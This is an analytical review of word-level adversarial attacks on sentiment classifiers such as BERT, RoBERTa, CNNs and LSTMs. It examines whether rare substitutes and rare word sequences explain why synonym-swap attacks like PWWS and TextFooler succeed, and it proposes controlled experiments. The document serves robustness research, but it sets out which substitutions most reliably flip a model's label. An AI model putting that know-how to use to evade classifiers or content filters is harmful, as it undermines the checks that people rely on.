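A comparison between random swaps and PWWS cannot isolate the effect of rarity, because the two methods replace different words. PWWS targets the words the model relies on most, while the random baseline often replaces words that barely affect the answer. Random swaps also replace more common words, so the frequency has further to fall. But that only partly explains why frequency falls more under random swaps, because the substitutes PWWS inserts are also about 2.7 times as common as the random ones.

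The prioritised baseline removes most of this difficulty. It chooses positions in the same way as the random baseline and takes synonyms from the same source, differing only in that it inserts the most damaging synonym. On IMDb, this raises the average log frequency of the substitutes used against RoBERTa from 3.4 to 3.6, making them slightly more common. Yet accuracy drops from 87.3% to 41.5%. Something other than average rarity must account for nearly all of that difference. Mozes and colleagues used the baselines to develop and test a method for detecting attacks and did not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from their published tables.

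### Are the most damaging synonyms the rarest ones?

If models failed mainly on rare words, a procedure that picks the most damaging synonym should pick rarer synonyms than one that picks at random. The two baselines make this easy to check for all three models.

| Dataset | Model | All substitutes: random | All substitutes: prioritised | Seen substitutes: random | Seen substitutes: prioritised | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: prioritised |
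|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% | 41.5% |
| IMDb | CNN | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| IMDb | LSTM | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 64.7% | 3.2% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 87.2% | 68.9% |
| SST-2 | CNN | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 71.8% | 50.3% |
| SST-2 | LSTM | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 73.4% | 48.5% |

For RoBERTa, among words that occur in the training set, the most damaging synonyms are on average as common as random ones, to one decimal place, on both datasets. This fits the finding in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* that successful and failed attacks on RoBERTa use about equally rare substitutes.

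The CNN and the LSTM show a different pattern. On IMDb, the most damaging synonyms for the LSTM have an average log frequency of 2.8, against 3.5 for random ones, so they are about half as common. When unseen words are excluded, they are less than a third as common. Choosing the most damaging synonyms therefore favours rare words beyond the base rate, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. The effect is weaker for the CNN and on SST-2, but among seen words it has the same direction in all four comparisons.

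On SST-2, the prioritised substitutes for the CNN and the LSTM are more common on average than random ones when unseen words are included, but rarer when they are excluded. This is because the prioritised baseline chose unseen words less often. The averages imply that about 32% of its substitutes were unseen, compared with about 47% of the random ones. One possible reason is that the shared "unknown" symbol adds little evidence for the wrong label, whereas a rare word with a badly learned embedding might add a lot.

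The Bayes factors suggest that the prioritised baseline also needs fewer swaps, since they grow with both the number of swaps and the frequency gap. Against the LSTM on IMDb, the prioritised baseline has the larger gap (d = 2.0 against 1.6) but a far smaller Bayes factor (above 10^5949 compared with above 10^9643). This can only be because it made fewer swaps, presumably stopping once the label had changed, so replacing more words does not explain the heavier damage.

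Random swaps also lower accuracy, by 6 to 8 percentage points for RoBERTa, about 12 to 13 for the CNN, and 12 on SST-2 and 18 on IMDb for the LSTM. Some of that loss may come from rarity, and some must come from WordNet synonyms that belong to a different sense of the word and so change the meaning. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies frequency while holding other things steady, such as Lu and colleagues' split of the candidate sets into rarer and more common substitutes.

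### Why the base rate changes with the length of the sequence

Word pairs and longer runs have a different base rate from single words because most long runs never occur in the training set. A swap cannot make a run with a count of zero any rarer. It can only leave the count at zero or raise it by creating a run that the training set contains.

As n grows, more texts therefore keep the same count, and very few get a higher one, since a random swap seldom produces a familiar four-word phrase. The counts by Lu and colleagues show the same pattern, with the share of unchanged texts (n-FC) growing with n and the share with a higher count (n-FA) shrinking. Nearly all their n-FC cases involve only word runs that never appear in the training set, so the growth in n-FC mostly reflects the size of that set, and a larger one would contain more of these runs.

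The number of swaps also matters. Suppose each four-word run in a test review has a 10% chance of occurring in the training set (an invented figure). A swap in the middle of the text alters four runs. If the runs were independent, the chance that all four were already absent from the training set would be 0.9^4, or 66%. Ten swaps far apart would alter 40 runs, and the same chance would fall to 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Replacing one word would therefore leave many texts no rarer by this measure, while replacing ten would make nearly all of them rarer, even if the substitutes were chosen at random.

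The detailed results in the earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper show differences of this kind. The table compares two attacks on the same CNN, using IMDb reviews.

| n | LocalSearch: n-FD | LocalSearch: n-FC | HotFlip: n-FD | HotFlip: n-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 2.2% | 93.6% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 14.0% | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 56.6% | 41.2% | 85.8% | 13.1% |

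The two attacks have almost the same n-FD share for single words and pairs, but they differ by 29 percentage points for four-word runs. That gap could just as well come from how many words each attack replaces, or from whether the replaced words were part of familiar phrases, so it doesn't establish that HotFlip selects more strongly for rare phrases.

Lu and colleagues recognise the base rate for large n, noting that choosing substitutes to lower n-gram frequency becomes little better than choosing them at random. They do not apply the same reasoning to word pairs, where it also holds, though less strongly.

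Synonym swaps also tend to make word pairs rarer for a reason that does not depend on Zipf's law. Writers choose words that go with their neighbours. "Strong" and "powerful" are both common, but people write "strong tea" and almost never "powerful tea". Even a substitute as frequent as the original word therefore tends to replace familiar pairs with unfamiliar ones. If an attack used only substitutes of about the same frequency as the originals, about half its swaps would produce a rarer word by chance, but probably well over half would produce rarer pairs. This may be why 2-FD covers slightly more attacks than 1-FD, and the difference need not mean that models are especially sensitive to rare pairs.

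No published study appears to compare attacks with a matched random baseline for word pairs. Lu and colleagues did substitute words at random in a separate test of model confidence, but they made one rarer and one more common version of each review, so the test can't show which outcome is more common. A matched baseline would replace words at the same positions in the same texts, choosing at random from the same candidate sets. An attack would show a preference for rare pairs only to the extent that its 2-FD share exceeded the baseline's. The attacks' share is 93.51%, so if random swaps already make nine texts in ten rarer, the excess can be only a few points.

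## Do rarer substitutes cause more errors when other things are equal?

In the earlier version of their paper, Lu and colleagues tested whether rare words cause errors by controlling how common the substitutes were. Rarer substitutes succeeded more often against all three models the team attacked. But they equalised only the number of candidates, so other differences between rare and common words may explain part of the result.

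### Attacks limited to rarer or more common substitutes

Lu and colleagues divided the candidate substitutes into words that occur less often in the training set than the word they would replace and words that occur more often. They dropped surplus words to make the two groups equal in size, because an attack with more candidates has more chances to succeed. They then attacked 1,000 IMDb test reviews with each group separately, using TextFooler with candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and PSO with candidates from HowNet. The table gives the attack success rates.

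| Attack | Model | Rarer substitutes | More common substitutes | Gap in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | 37.6% | 12.0% | 25.6 | +213.3% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | 39.9% | 13.5% | 26.4 | +195.5% |
| TextFooler | CNN | 44.2% | 16.6% | 27.6 | +166.2% |
| PSO | BERT | 64.2% | 46.9% | 17.3 | +36.9% |
| PSO | LSTM | 60.1% | 43.5% | 16.6 | +38.2% |
| PSO | CNN | 69.3% | 42.5% | 26.8 | +63.0% |

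The rarer group did better in all six comparisons, by 17 to 28 percentage points. With about 1,000 reviews per attack, even the smallest gap is roughly seven times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

The relative increases are the published figures, but they do not match the formula in the original caption. That formula divides the gap by the success rate of the rarer group, whereas the published figures use the success rate of the more common group. For TextFooler against BERT, 25.6/12.0 gives the published 213%, while 25.6/37.6 would give 68%. Rarer substitutes roughly tripled TextFooler's success rate, and limiting it to more common ones removed about two-thirds of its successes. For PSO, the same limit removed only 27% of successes against BERT, 28% against the LSTM and 39% against the CNN.

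Lu and colleagues left this experiment out of the 2024 version without giving a reason. Authors often cut papers for length, so the omission doesn't mean the result is wrong, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

The choice of attack mattered about as much as frequency. Against BERT and the LSTM, PSO with more common substitutes succeeded more often than TextFooler with rarer ones. The two attacks use different sources of substitutes and different search methods, so the table cannot show which difference made PSO stronger.

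### What the two groups contain

More common substitutes still succeeded on 12% to 47% of reviews, so an attack does not need words rarer than the ones it replaces. The broader hypothesis about sequences could still hold, because Lu and colleagues sorted the candidates by single-word counts. A more common word can still create an unseen pair, as "stunning" did in "stunning by". Sorting the candidates by pair counts would test this, but Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

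The groups also classify substitutes as rarer or more common only relative to the word they replace. A substitute that occurs 2,000 times is in the rarer group if the original occurs 20,000 times, and one that occurs five times is in the more common group if the original occurs twice. This overlap probably makes the comparison less sensitive to the effect of absolute rarity. But every word that never occurs in the training data is in the rarer group, since a word more common than the original must occur at least once. Some of the gap may come from these unseen words rather than from words that occur a few times.

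The relative sorting may also explain an apparent conflict with Mozes and colleagues' baselines, where the synonyms that did RoBERTa the most damage were no rarer on average than random ones. Those baselines mostly compared one rare word with another. A substitute may do more damage if it is rarer than the original, but making it even rarer may add little. But the victim models and synonym lists also differed, so the conflict may have another explanation.

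### Rarer and more common versions of the same review

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced words at random instead of using an attack. They made two versions of each IMDb test review, one with a lower average n-gram frequency (n-FD) and one with a higher average (n-FA). They did this for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, then recorded a CNN's confidence in the correct label. The CNN was about as confident on the n-FA versions as on the originals, but less confident on the n-FD versions. Lu and colleagues published graphs without averages, so the size of the drop is hard to state.

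The swaps were random, so no search procedure had picked them for the damage they would do. The n-FA versions also act as a partial control, because if any clumsy synonym swap made the CNN less confident, its confidence should have fallen on both versions.

That control works only if both versions contain the same number of swaps, of similar quality, and Lu and colleagues report neither the number nor the quality. Random swaps usually lower word frequency, so a version with a higher average frequency is harder to produce and may contain fewer changed words. It also has to replace words that have synonyms more common than themselves, and the CNN may rely less on those words.

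For longer sequences, the swaps probably also differ in quality. A swap that raises the average pair count usually creates pairs that already occur in the training reviews, which tend to be grammatical. A swap that creates "stunning by" adds nothing to the count. The n-FA versions may therefore read more naturally than the n-FD versions, which could help the CNN regardless of how frequent the individual words are.

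### Allowing only equally frequent substitutes

Mozes and colleagues tried a different restriction in a preliminary experiment, allowing attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the replaced words. They wanted to know whether their detection method, which relies on a drop in frequency, would work against such attacks. The restriction made the attacks substantially weaker, as the frequency hypothesis predicts, but their explanation was the smaller number of candidates, and they gave no figures.

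Shorter candidate lists could greatly reduce an attack's success rate. In the 2024 version of Lu and colleagues' paper, TextFooler without the frequency restriction cut accuracy on IMDb from 94.1% to 36.2% for BERT, from 87.4% to 8.2% for the LSTM and from 88.7% to 5.8% for the CNN. Those figures imply success rates of about 62%, 91% and 93%, well above the 38%, 40% and 44% for the rarer group alone. The comparison is rough because the candidate lists may have come from different sources.

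Mozes and colleagues could have separated the effect of frequency from that of list length by running a second attack with equally short lists of candidate substitutes, drawn without regard to frequency. If both attacks had weakened equally, having fewer candidates would have been enough to explain the result.

### Other differences between rare and common substitutes

A rarer substitute may be a worse synonym. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual substitutions from four attacks on BERT, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. If a swap changes the meaning, the model's new label may not be an error. So if rare candidates are further from the original in meaning, they would succeed more often even against a model that knew every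 word. Lu and colleagues did not compare how close in meaning their two groups were.

Many substitutes also belong to the wrong sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, but WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under another sense of "recommend". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made when attacking a BERT classifier on AG News. About 20% used a synonym for the right sense, while 75% used one for a different sense. These figures are approximate because a program identified the senses.

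Counter-fitted embeddings were no better as a source of substitutes. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a replaced word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and about one for a wrong sense. Around 27 of the 30 were not synonyms or antonyms listed in WordNet, or other forms of the same word. Some of these may be acceptable near-synonyms missing from WordNet. But TextFooler's candidates in the split experiment came from the same kind of embeddings, so both groups probably contained many poor substitutes.

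Wrong senses might narrow the gap in errors between rare and common substitutes instead of widening it. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, cites the linguist George Zipf's observation that frequent words tend to have more senses. Its classifier also made more errors on the more frequent synonyms. If common substitutes are more likely to have the wrong sense, they may change the meaning more often, which would help attacks that use them and hide part of any effect of rarity.

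Sentiment strength matters too, because IMDb's labels depend on it. Replacing "superb" with the more common "fine" weakens a review's praise, while replacing "good" with the rarer "sublime" strengthens it. A fair comparison needs rare and common substitutes that express equally strong approval or disapproval.

For BERT, the effect of a word's rarity is also hard to separate from the effect of splitting it into pieces. *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) describes how rarer words are split into more pieces, and names word frequency as a probable confounder when researchers link splitting to performance. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing strings that fell just inside the arbitrary cutoff of a model's vocabulary with similar strings just outside it. In language models with 850 million parameters, a string kept whole received,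 on average, about 2.7 times as much probability as it would have if split in two.

Splitting therefore has its own effect, at least when a model predicts text. But it cannot fully explain the gap between rarer and more common substitutes in the split experiment, because the CNN and the LSTM process whole words. Under TextFooler, the gap was 27.6 points for the CNN and 26.4 for the LSTM, slightly larger than BERT's 25.6.

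The two attacks may also have been able to replace different words. A very frequent word such as "good" may have no synonym that is more common. If Lu and colleagues equalised the number of candidates separately for each word, "good" would have had none in either group, and both attacks could have changed the same words. If they equalised only the total number, the attack with rarer candidates could have replaced "good" while the other could not. Sentiment classifiers probably rely heavily on such words, so this difference alone could produce a large gap. Lu and colleagues do not specify which method they used.

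### A test that would isolate frequency

Invented words would avoid these problems, because researchers could give them identical meanings and choose how often each one appears. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, did this with Wikipedia text by replacing every occurrence of a chosen word with one of several invented words. For "cat", about half the occurrences would become CAT_1, a quarter CAT_2, an eighth CAT_3 and so on. The invented words for each chosen word appeared in roughly the same contexts, but the length and direction of their embeddings still changed with frequency.

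Researchers could adapt the method to word-level attacks as follows:

1. Choose several hundred words that influence a sentiment classifier, and give each one a set of twins whose training counts range from one to several thousand.
2. Enter every twin in the model's vocabulary as a single piece, then train the classifier on the altered reviews.
3. Replace the chosen words in unseen reviews with twins of one frequency at a time, always at the same positions, and record the errors.
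4. Run an attack twice on the same reviews, offering it equal numbers of rare twins in one run and common twins in the other.

If errors rose as the twins became rarer, frequency would have to be the cause, because meaning, sense, sentiment and splitting would all be the same. The experiment would need many words and several random assignments of twins, since a twin that occurs only four times could land mostly in negative reviews by chance. Such accidents are part of what makes rare words hard to learn, so the experiment would aim to measure their average effect rather than remove them.

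Small changes to the design would test related explanations. Researchers could split some twins into two pieces, without changing how often they appear, to measure the effect of splitting. They could also keep a twin common but never place it beside certain neighbours, to test rare word pairs separately from rare words. For pre-trained models, they would also need to vary a twin's frequency in pre-training and in fine-tuning independently.

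### Studies that have run part of the test

No published study appears to have run this test on a word-level attack, but researchers have done parts of it. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, pre-trained versions of BERT from scratch while controlling how often 60 verbs appeared. Each verb form occurred between 1 and 10,000 times, with singular and plural forms equally frequent. The models then had to choose the verb form, such as "add" or "adds", that agreed with the subject of a sentence. They made fewer errors on verbs that appeared more often in pre-training. Rarity in pre-training can therefore cause errors in BERT, at least in grammar.

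A word's rarity in the fine-tuning data may matter much less. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave every word piece in a small GPT-style model an interchangeable duplicate and chose between the two at random throughout pre-training. The model needed about 17% more data to perform as well as one without duplicates, so it transferred much but not all of what it learned from one copy to the other.

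Schäfer and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, using only one copy of each word piece. Average accuracy was 71% both on texts written with that copy and on texts written with the copy missing from fine-tuning. Word pieces that never appeared in the fine-tuning data therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy when the model already knew them from pre-training.

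This weakens the case for explaining attacks on BERT and RoBERTa by counts from the fine-tuning data alone, but it is not conclusive. The duplicates were equally common in pre-training, and Schäfer and colleagues froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, so the embeddings of the two copies could not diverge. They also measured average accuracy, whereas an attack searches for the worst case.

More recent experiments vary frequency without attacking a classifier. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, added new tokens to GPT-2 and found that the model relied more on similar contexts when the current one was rare. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that language models perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones. However, White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, found that very rare words lowered accuracy on grammatical choices by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage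 points.

The missing attack experiment could be done with little compute. Schäfer and colleagues' small model took about six hours to pre-train on one consumer graphics card, and a CNN or LSTM classifier would need no pre-training beyond its word embeddings.

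## What could make a model unreliable on rare words and sequences?

At least four mechanisms could make a model unreliable on rare wording. A rare word may appear in too few labelled examples for the model to learn which class it signals. Training may adjust the word's vector too few times. BERT and RoBERTa may split the word into unhelpful pieces. Finally, a familiar word may appear beside words it never appeared beside in training.

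Lu and colleagues say only that neural networks cannot learn well from small samples without special techniques, and that failures on such samples barely affect overall accuracy. They do not say which of the four mechanisms is responsible. All four have some support from research on other subjects, but hardly anyone has tested whether they explain adversarial attacks.

### Noisy class statistics

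A sentiment classifier learns which words tend to occur in positive reviews and which in negative ones. For a rare word, that tendency can be pure luck. Take a neutral word that is equally likely to occur in either class, and suppose it occurs in four training reviews. The chance that all four have the same label is:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

One in eight such words will therefore look like a perfect signal of praise or of criticism. More generally, the standard error of a word's estimated class share is:

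SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true share (0.5 for a neutral word) and n is the number of occurrences.

| Occurrences | Standard error of class share | Chance that all fall in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 0.08 | practically zero |
| 400 | 0.025 | practically zero |

In a simple word-counting classifier, chance can distort the effect of a rare word far more than that of a common one. Suppose the classifier adds 1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. A word seen in four negative reviews and no positive ones then multiplies the odds of "negative" by (4 + 1)/(0 + 1), or 5. A neutral word seen 400 times might by chance appear 220 times in negative reviews and 180 times in positive ones, which is two standard errors from an even split. It would multiply the odds by only 221/181, or about 1.2.

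An attack searches for substitutes whose errors push the text towards the wrong label, whereas random substitutes would push some texts towards the right label and others towards the wrong one. Suppose a word in a positive review has ten neutral substitutes, each with four training occurrences. Each substitute has a 1 in 16 chance of having occurred only in negative reviews, so the chance that at least one of them did is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. With 50 candidates, the most that TextFooler gathers for a word, the chance is 96%. If the substitutes had 400 occurrences each, the search would find none with a comparable skew.

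If this mechanism matters, successful substitutes should have occurred in the wrong class more often than unused candidates of the same frequency. Counting how often each word occurs in each class would be enough to test this, but no published study appears to have done so. PWWS does use class statistics when it replaces names, choosing a frequent name that is absent from texts with the correct label. Because these names are common, a word's uneven distribution across classes can help an attacker even when the word is not rare.

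The mechanism also predicts that words seen a few times do more damage than words never seen, which have no class statistics. This may partly explain why, in the baseline attacks that Mozes and colleagues ran against the CNN and the LSTM on SST-2, the most damaging synonyms were unseen words less often than randomly chosen synonyms were.

### Too few updates to a word's vector

A neural classifier represents each word as a vector, and training adjusts that vector mainly when the word occurs. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects rare words, using vectors from a translation model and from word2vec, which learns word vectors from plain text. They called the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary popular and the rest rare.

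Popular words had sensible nearest neighbours, such as "pretty" for "quite". But the rare word "Peking" had close neighbours such as "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" ranked only 30,938th. For "dairy", "milk" ranked 10,165th. Gong and colleagues suggest that word vectors start close to the origin and that those of rare words stay there because training seldom moves them. In their measurements, popular words' vectors moved about twice as far during training as rare words' vectors.

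They also report that more than 90% of rare words' nearest neighbours were themselves rare. But they defined 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so most neighbours would be rare even if chosen at random. The misplaced synonyms are more persuasive, although they come from a handful of selected examples.

Gong and colleagues anticipated the frequency hypothesis when they warned that a classifier's label might change if a rare word replaced a popular one, or the reverse. As a remedy, they trained a second network to predict from a word's vector whether the word is rare, and penalised the main model when the prediction was right. On unaltered texts, this raised accuracy from 92.41% to 93.07% on IMDb and from 90.47% to 91.73% on AG News. They did not attack the classifiers, so it is unknown whether mixing the vectors of rare and popular words makes synonym swaps less damaging.

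Rare words' vectors can also end up badly placed because training moves them too often in the same direction. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in models that predict words. At each prediction, training pulls the correct word's vector towards the model's internal state and pushes every other word's vector away. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so its vector is almost always pushed away, in much the same direction as the vectors of other rare words. These vectors therefore cluster together. In a translation model, Gao and colleagues found nearly all the word vectors inside a narrow cone.

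*Frequency-Aware Contrastive Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports the same crowding of rare words in translation models. Gao and colleagues proposed penalizing similarity between vectors, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty is not guaranteed to solve the problem.

This crowding depends on the model using the same vectors for its input words and its possible output words. A CNN or LSTM sentiment classifier outputs two labels, not words, so its training doesn't push rare words' vectors together in this way. BERT's pre-training uses shared vectors to fill in blanks, so BERT could have the problem, but Gao and colleagues did not study BERT. Crowding might even make some swaps safer. If a rare substitute's vector lies close to those of many other rare words, the model may treat it as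 a generic rare word instead of as evidence for the wrong label.

### How slowly gradient descent learns rare words

The number of updates is only part of the problem, because the size of each update also depends on frequency. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the average error. Rare words contribute little to that average, so their parameters barely move. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each word has one parameter to learn:

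distance left after t steps = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ × starting distance

Here πₖ is the frequency of the k-th most common word and α is the step size. Raising α would speed up learning for rare words, but above 1/π₁ training becomes unstable for the most common word. Under Zipf's law πₖ/π₁ is 1/k, so with α at 1/π₁ the share of the distance remaining after t steps is (1 − 1/k)ᵗ. Halving the distance then takes about 7 steps for the 10th most common word, 700 for the 1,000th and 7,000 for the 10,000th.

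Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, avoids much of this. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels the effect of frequency. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the words to be predicted by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. They saw the same pattern in images when they added about 10,000 classes with five images each to a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the added classes.

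These results concern the words a model must predict, whereas a classifier receives words as input. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) comes closer to the classifier's case. It analyses a very simple model that predicts the next word from the current one, using a table of weights with one row per input word. Under gradient descent, each row's learning speed is proportional to its word's frequency. For text that follows Zipf's law, the number of steps needed for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. With sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size.

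Text classifiers are also usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, so slow learning of this kind probably doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed. But Adam does not remove the gap completely. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Adam still lagged on rare items in a test of factual recall, and that a newer optimizer, Muon, learned them faster and more evenly.

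However, a better optimizer can't supply more examples of a rare word. If a neutral word happens to occur in four negative reviews, Adam may learn the false association faster. Attacks with rare words should therefore work better on a classifier trained with gradient descent if the main weakness is slow learning, but may work better on one trained with Adam if it is noisy class statistics. Training the same CNN both ways and attacking each version would take little compute, but no published study appears to have done it.

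### Under-trained tokens, the extreme case

Some large language models have tokens in their vocabulary that almost never appeared in their training data. A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a whole word or a piece of one. Developers usually choose the tokens by training a separate program, the tokenizer, on a sample of text. If that sample differs from the model's training data, some tokens will hardly ever occur in training.

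*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to find these tokens. In most models, the input vector of a token that never occurs in training stays at its small starting value, or shrinks if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Short vectors are therefore a sign of under-trained tokens. In OLMo, whose training data is public, measures of this kind tracked how often tokens occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude, so they carry information about moderately rare tokens as well as unseen ones.

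Land and Bartolo checked suspect tokens by prompting each model to repeat them. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The well-known token "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two models share a tokenizer. GPT-J's training data differed more than GPT-2's from the text used to build that tokenizer, and 200 of GPT-J's 999 suspect tokens failed, compared with 67 of 999 for the largest GPT-2 model tested. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and only 10 of its 993 suspect tokens failed. A token's behaviour therefore depends on how often it appeared in the particular model's training data.

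Later work with a broader test found many more faulty tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of tokens. These tokens may not all be under-trained, because a model processes a token as a unit and may not know the spelling of one it has seen often. For 15% to 29% of the faulty tokens, the models failed only the character count.

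Under-trained tokens show that a model can fail on tokens it almost never saw in training. They are weak evidence about word-level attacks, because most are fragments of usernames, computer code or foreign words, and synonym lists don't contain tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp". When an attack inserts a rare English word, a model like BERT usually splits it into pieces that have occurred many times in other words.

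### Splitting rare words into pieces

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so it must split most rare words into pieces. "Odoriferous" might become "odor", "ifer" and "ous". The model then has to infer the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. This could help, because the pieces are usually well trained, but it could also hurt, because a word such as "priceless" means nearly the opposite of what its parts suggest. Some pieces are also rare, and Gong and colleagues note that these remain difficult to train.

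Tang and colleagues' repair experiments show both effects. The tokenizers they studied build each token by merging shorter ones in fixed steps. They deleted the last merge for every faulty token, which forced the models to process those strings as smaller pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 37% of the faulty tokens but broke 10% of the tokens that had worked. In Qwen3.8-27B, it repaired 41% and broke 6%. For example, "infrastructure" depends on a merge that creates the faulty token "rastructure". Without that merge, the word became three pieces, and the model failed at least one of the tests on it.

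Tang and colleagues then searched for the best alternative split for each faulty token and left all other tokens unchanged. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens across the ten models and broke none of the others. Splitting a badly learned token into familiar pieces therefore often helps, although splitting a well-learned word can do harm. The tests involved repeating, spelling and counting, so they are only indirect evidence of how splitting would affect a sentiment label.

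In Lu and colleagues' experiment with TextFooler, rarer substitutes had about as large an advantage against the CNN and the LSTM, which never split words, as against BERT. Splitting could still contribute to BERT's errors, because similar advantages may have different causes. Noisy statistics and poor vectors may account for more of the CNN's errors, and splitting for more of BERT's. No published attack study appears to have tested this by comparing whole words with split words of equal frequency.

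### Familiar words in unfamiliar combinations

The other three mechanisms concern single words or pieces of words, but Lu and colleagues think pairs of adjacent words explain attacks best. A pair can be new even when both of its words are common, as with "stunning by". Nearly all possible pairs are new to any classifier. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a training set of 6 million words can contain fewer than 6 million of them, or less than 0.24%.

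More text does not solve this for the rarest words. If a vocabulary of 30,000 words followed Zipf's law and words occurred independently, the rarest word would appear twice in a row about once per 107 billion words. Kunstner and Bach give a figure of once per billion, but they appear to have left out the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.

A model must therefore judge most combinations from what it has learned about their parts and about similar combinations. The best evidence that models do this imperfectly comes from LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they built an artificial language in which every sentence had a known one:

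1. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language.
2. They drew 1 million sentences from it and trained new GPT-2 and LSTM models on them.
3. They compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

They measured the error on a sentence x as:

error(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_true(x)

With natural logarithms, an error of −2.3 means the model gives the sentence a tenth of its true probability. The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer. LeBrun and colleagues then damaged well-formed sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens up to 30 times. The models gave the heavily damaged sentences too much probability.

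Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off before the shortfall disappeared. After about five passes through the original training set, a medium-sized GPT-2 model gave almost exactly the right probabilities to both the rare and the common sentences in it. The model still made errors on sentences it had not been trained on, so the errors came from a failure to generalise rather than from slow learning.

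LeBrun and colleagues tested neither classifiers nor attacks, and a sentiment classifier estimates the probability of a label rather than of a sentence, so their results apply to attacks only by analogy. The results still make it plausible that neural networks represent rare sequences badly even when the individual tokens are familiar. They are also a reason to be cautious about using a language model's probabilities to detect attacked texts.

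Unfamiliar word combinations can't be enough on their own to cause errors, because ordinary texts are full of them. Most four-word runs in a typical IMDb test review are missing from the training set, yet Lu and colleagues' CNN labelled 88.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. To cause an error, an unfamiliar combination must also push the model towards the wrong label. No published attack experiment appears to have isolated this effect.

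### Frequency in the task data and in pre-training

For a pre-trained model, a word such as "resplendent" can be missing from the task data and still be familiar from pre-training. Which text matters depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | Text that matters for a CNN or LSTM | Text that matters for BERT or RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy class statistics | Labelled task data | Labelled task data |
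| Few updates to a vector | Task data, plus any text used to pre-train the word vectors | Mostly pre-training text |
| Splitting into pieces | Does not apply | Text used to choose the tokens |
| Unfamiliar combinations | Task data | Both task data and pre-training text |

Class statistics come from the task data, because pre-training text has no sentiment labels. But pre-training should weaken the influence of these statistics. BERT starts fine-tuning with a useful vector for a word like "resplendent", close to the vectors for other words of praise, so four misleading reviews may not change it much. A CNN that starts with random vectors can learn the word only from those four reviews.

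This would explain why, in Mozes and colleagues' baselines, the most damaging synonyms for the LSTM were rarer than random ones, while those for RoBERTa were not. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because rarer substitutes had almost as large an advantage against BERT as against the CNN. Pre-training also does not guarantee good estimates for rare sequences. When LeBrun and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on their artificial language, it still gave rare sentences too little probability.

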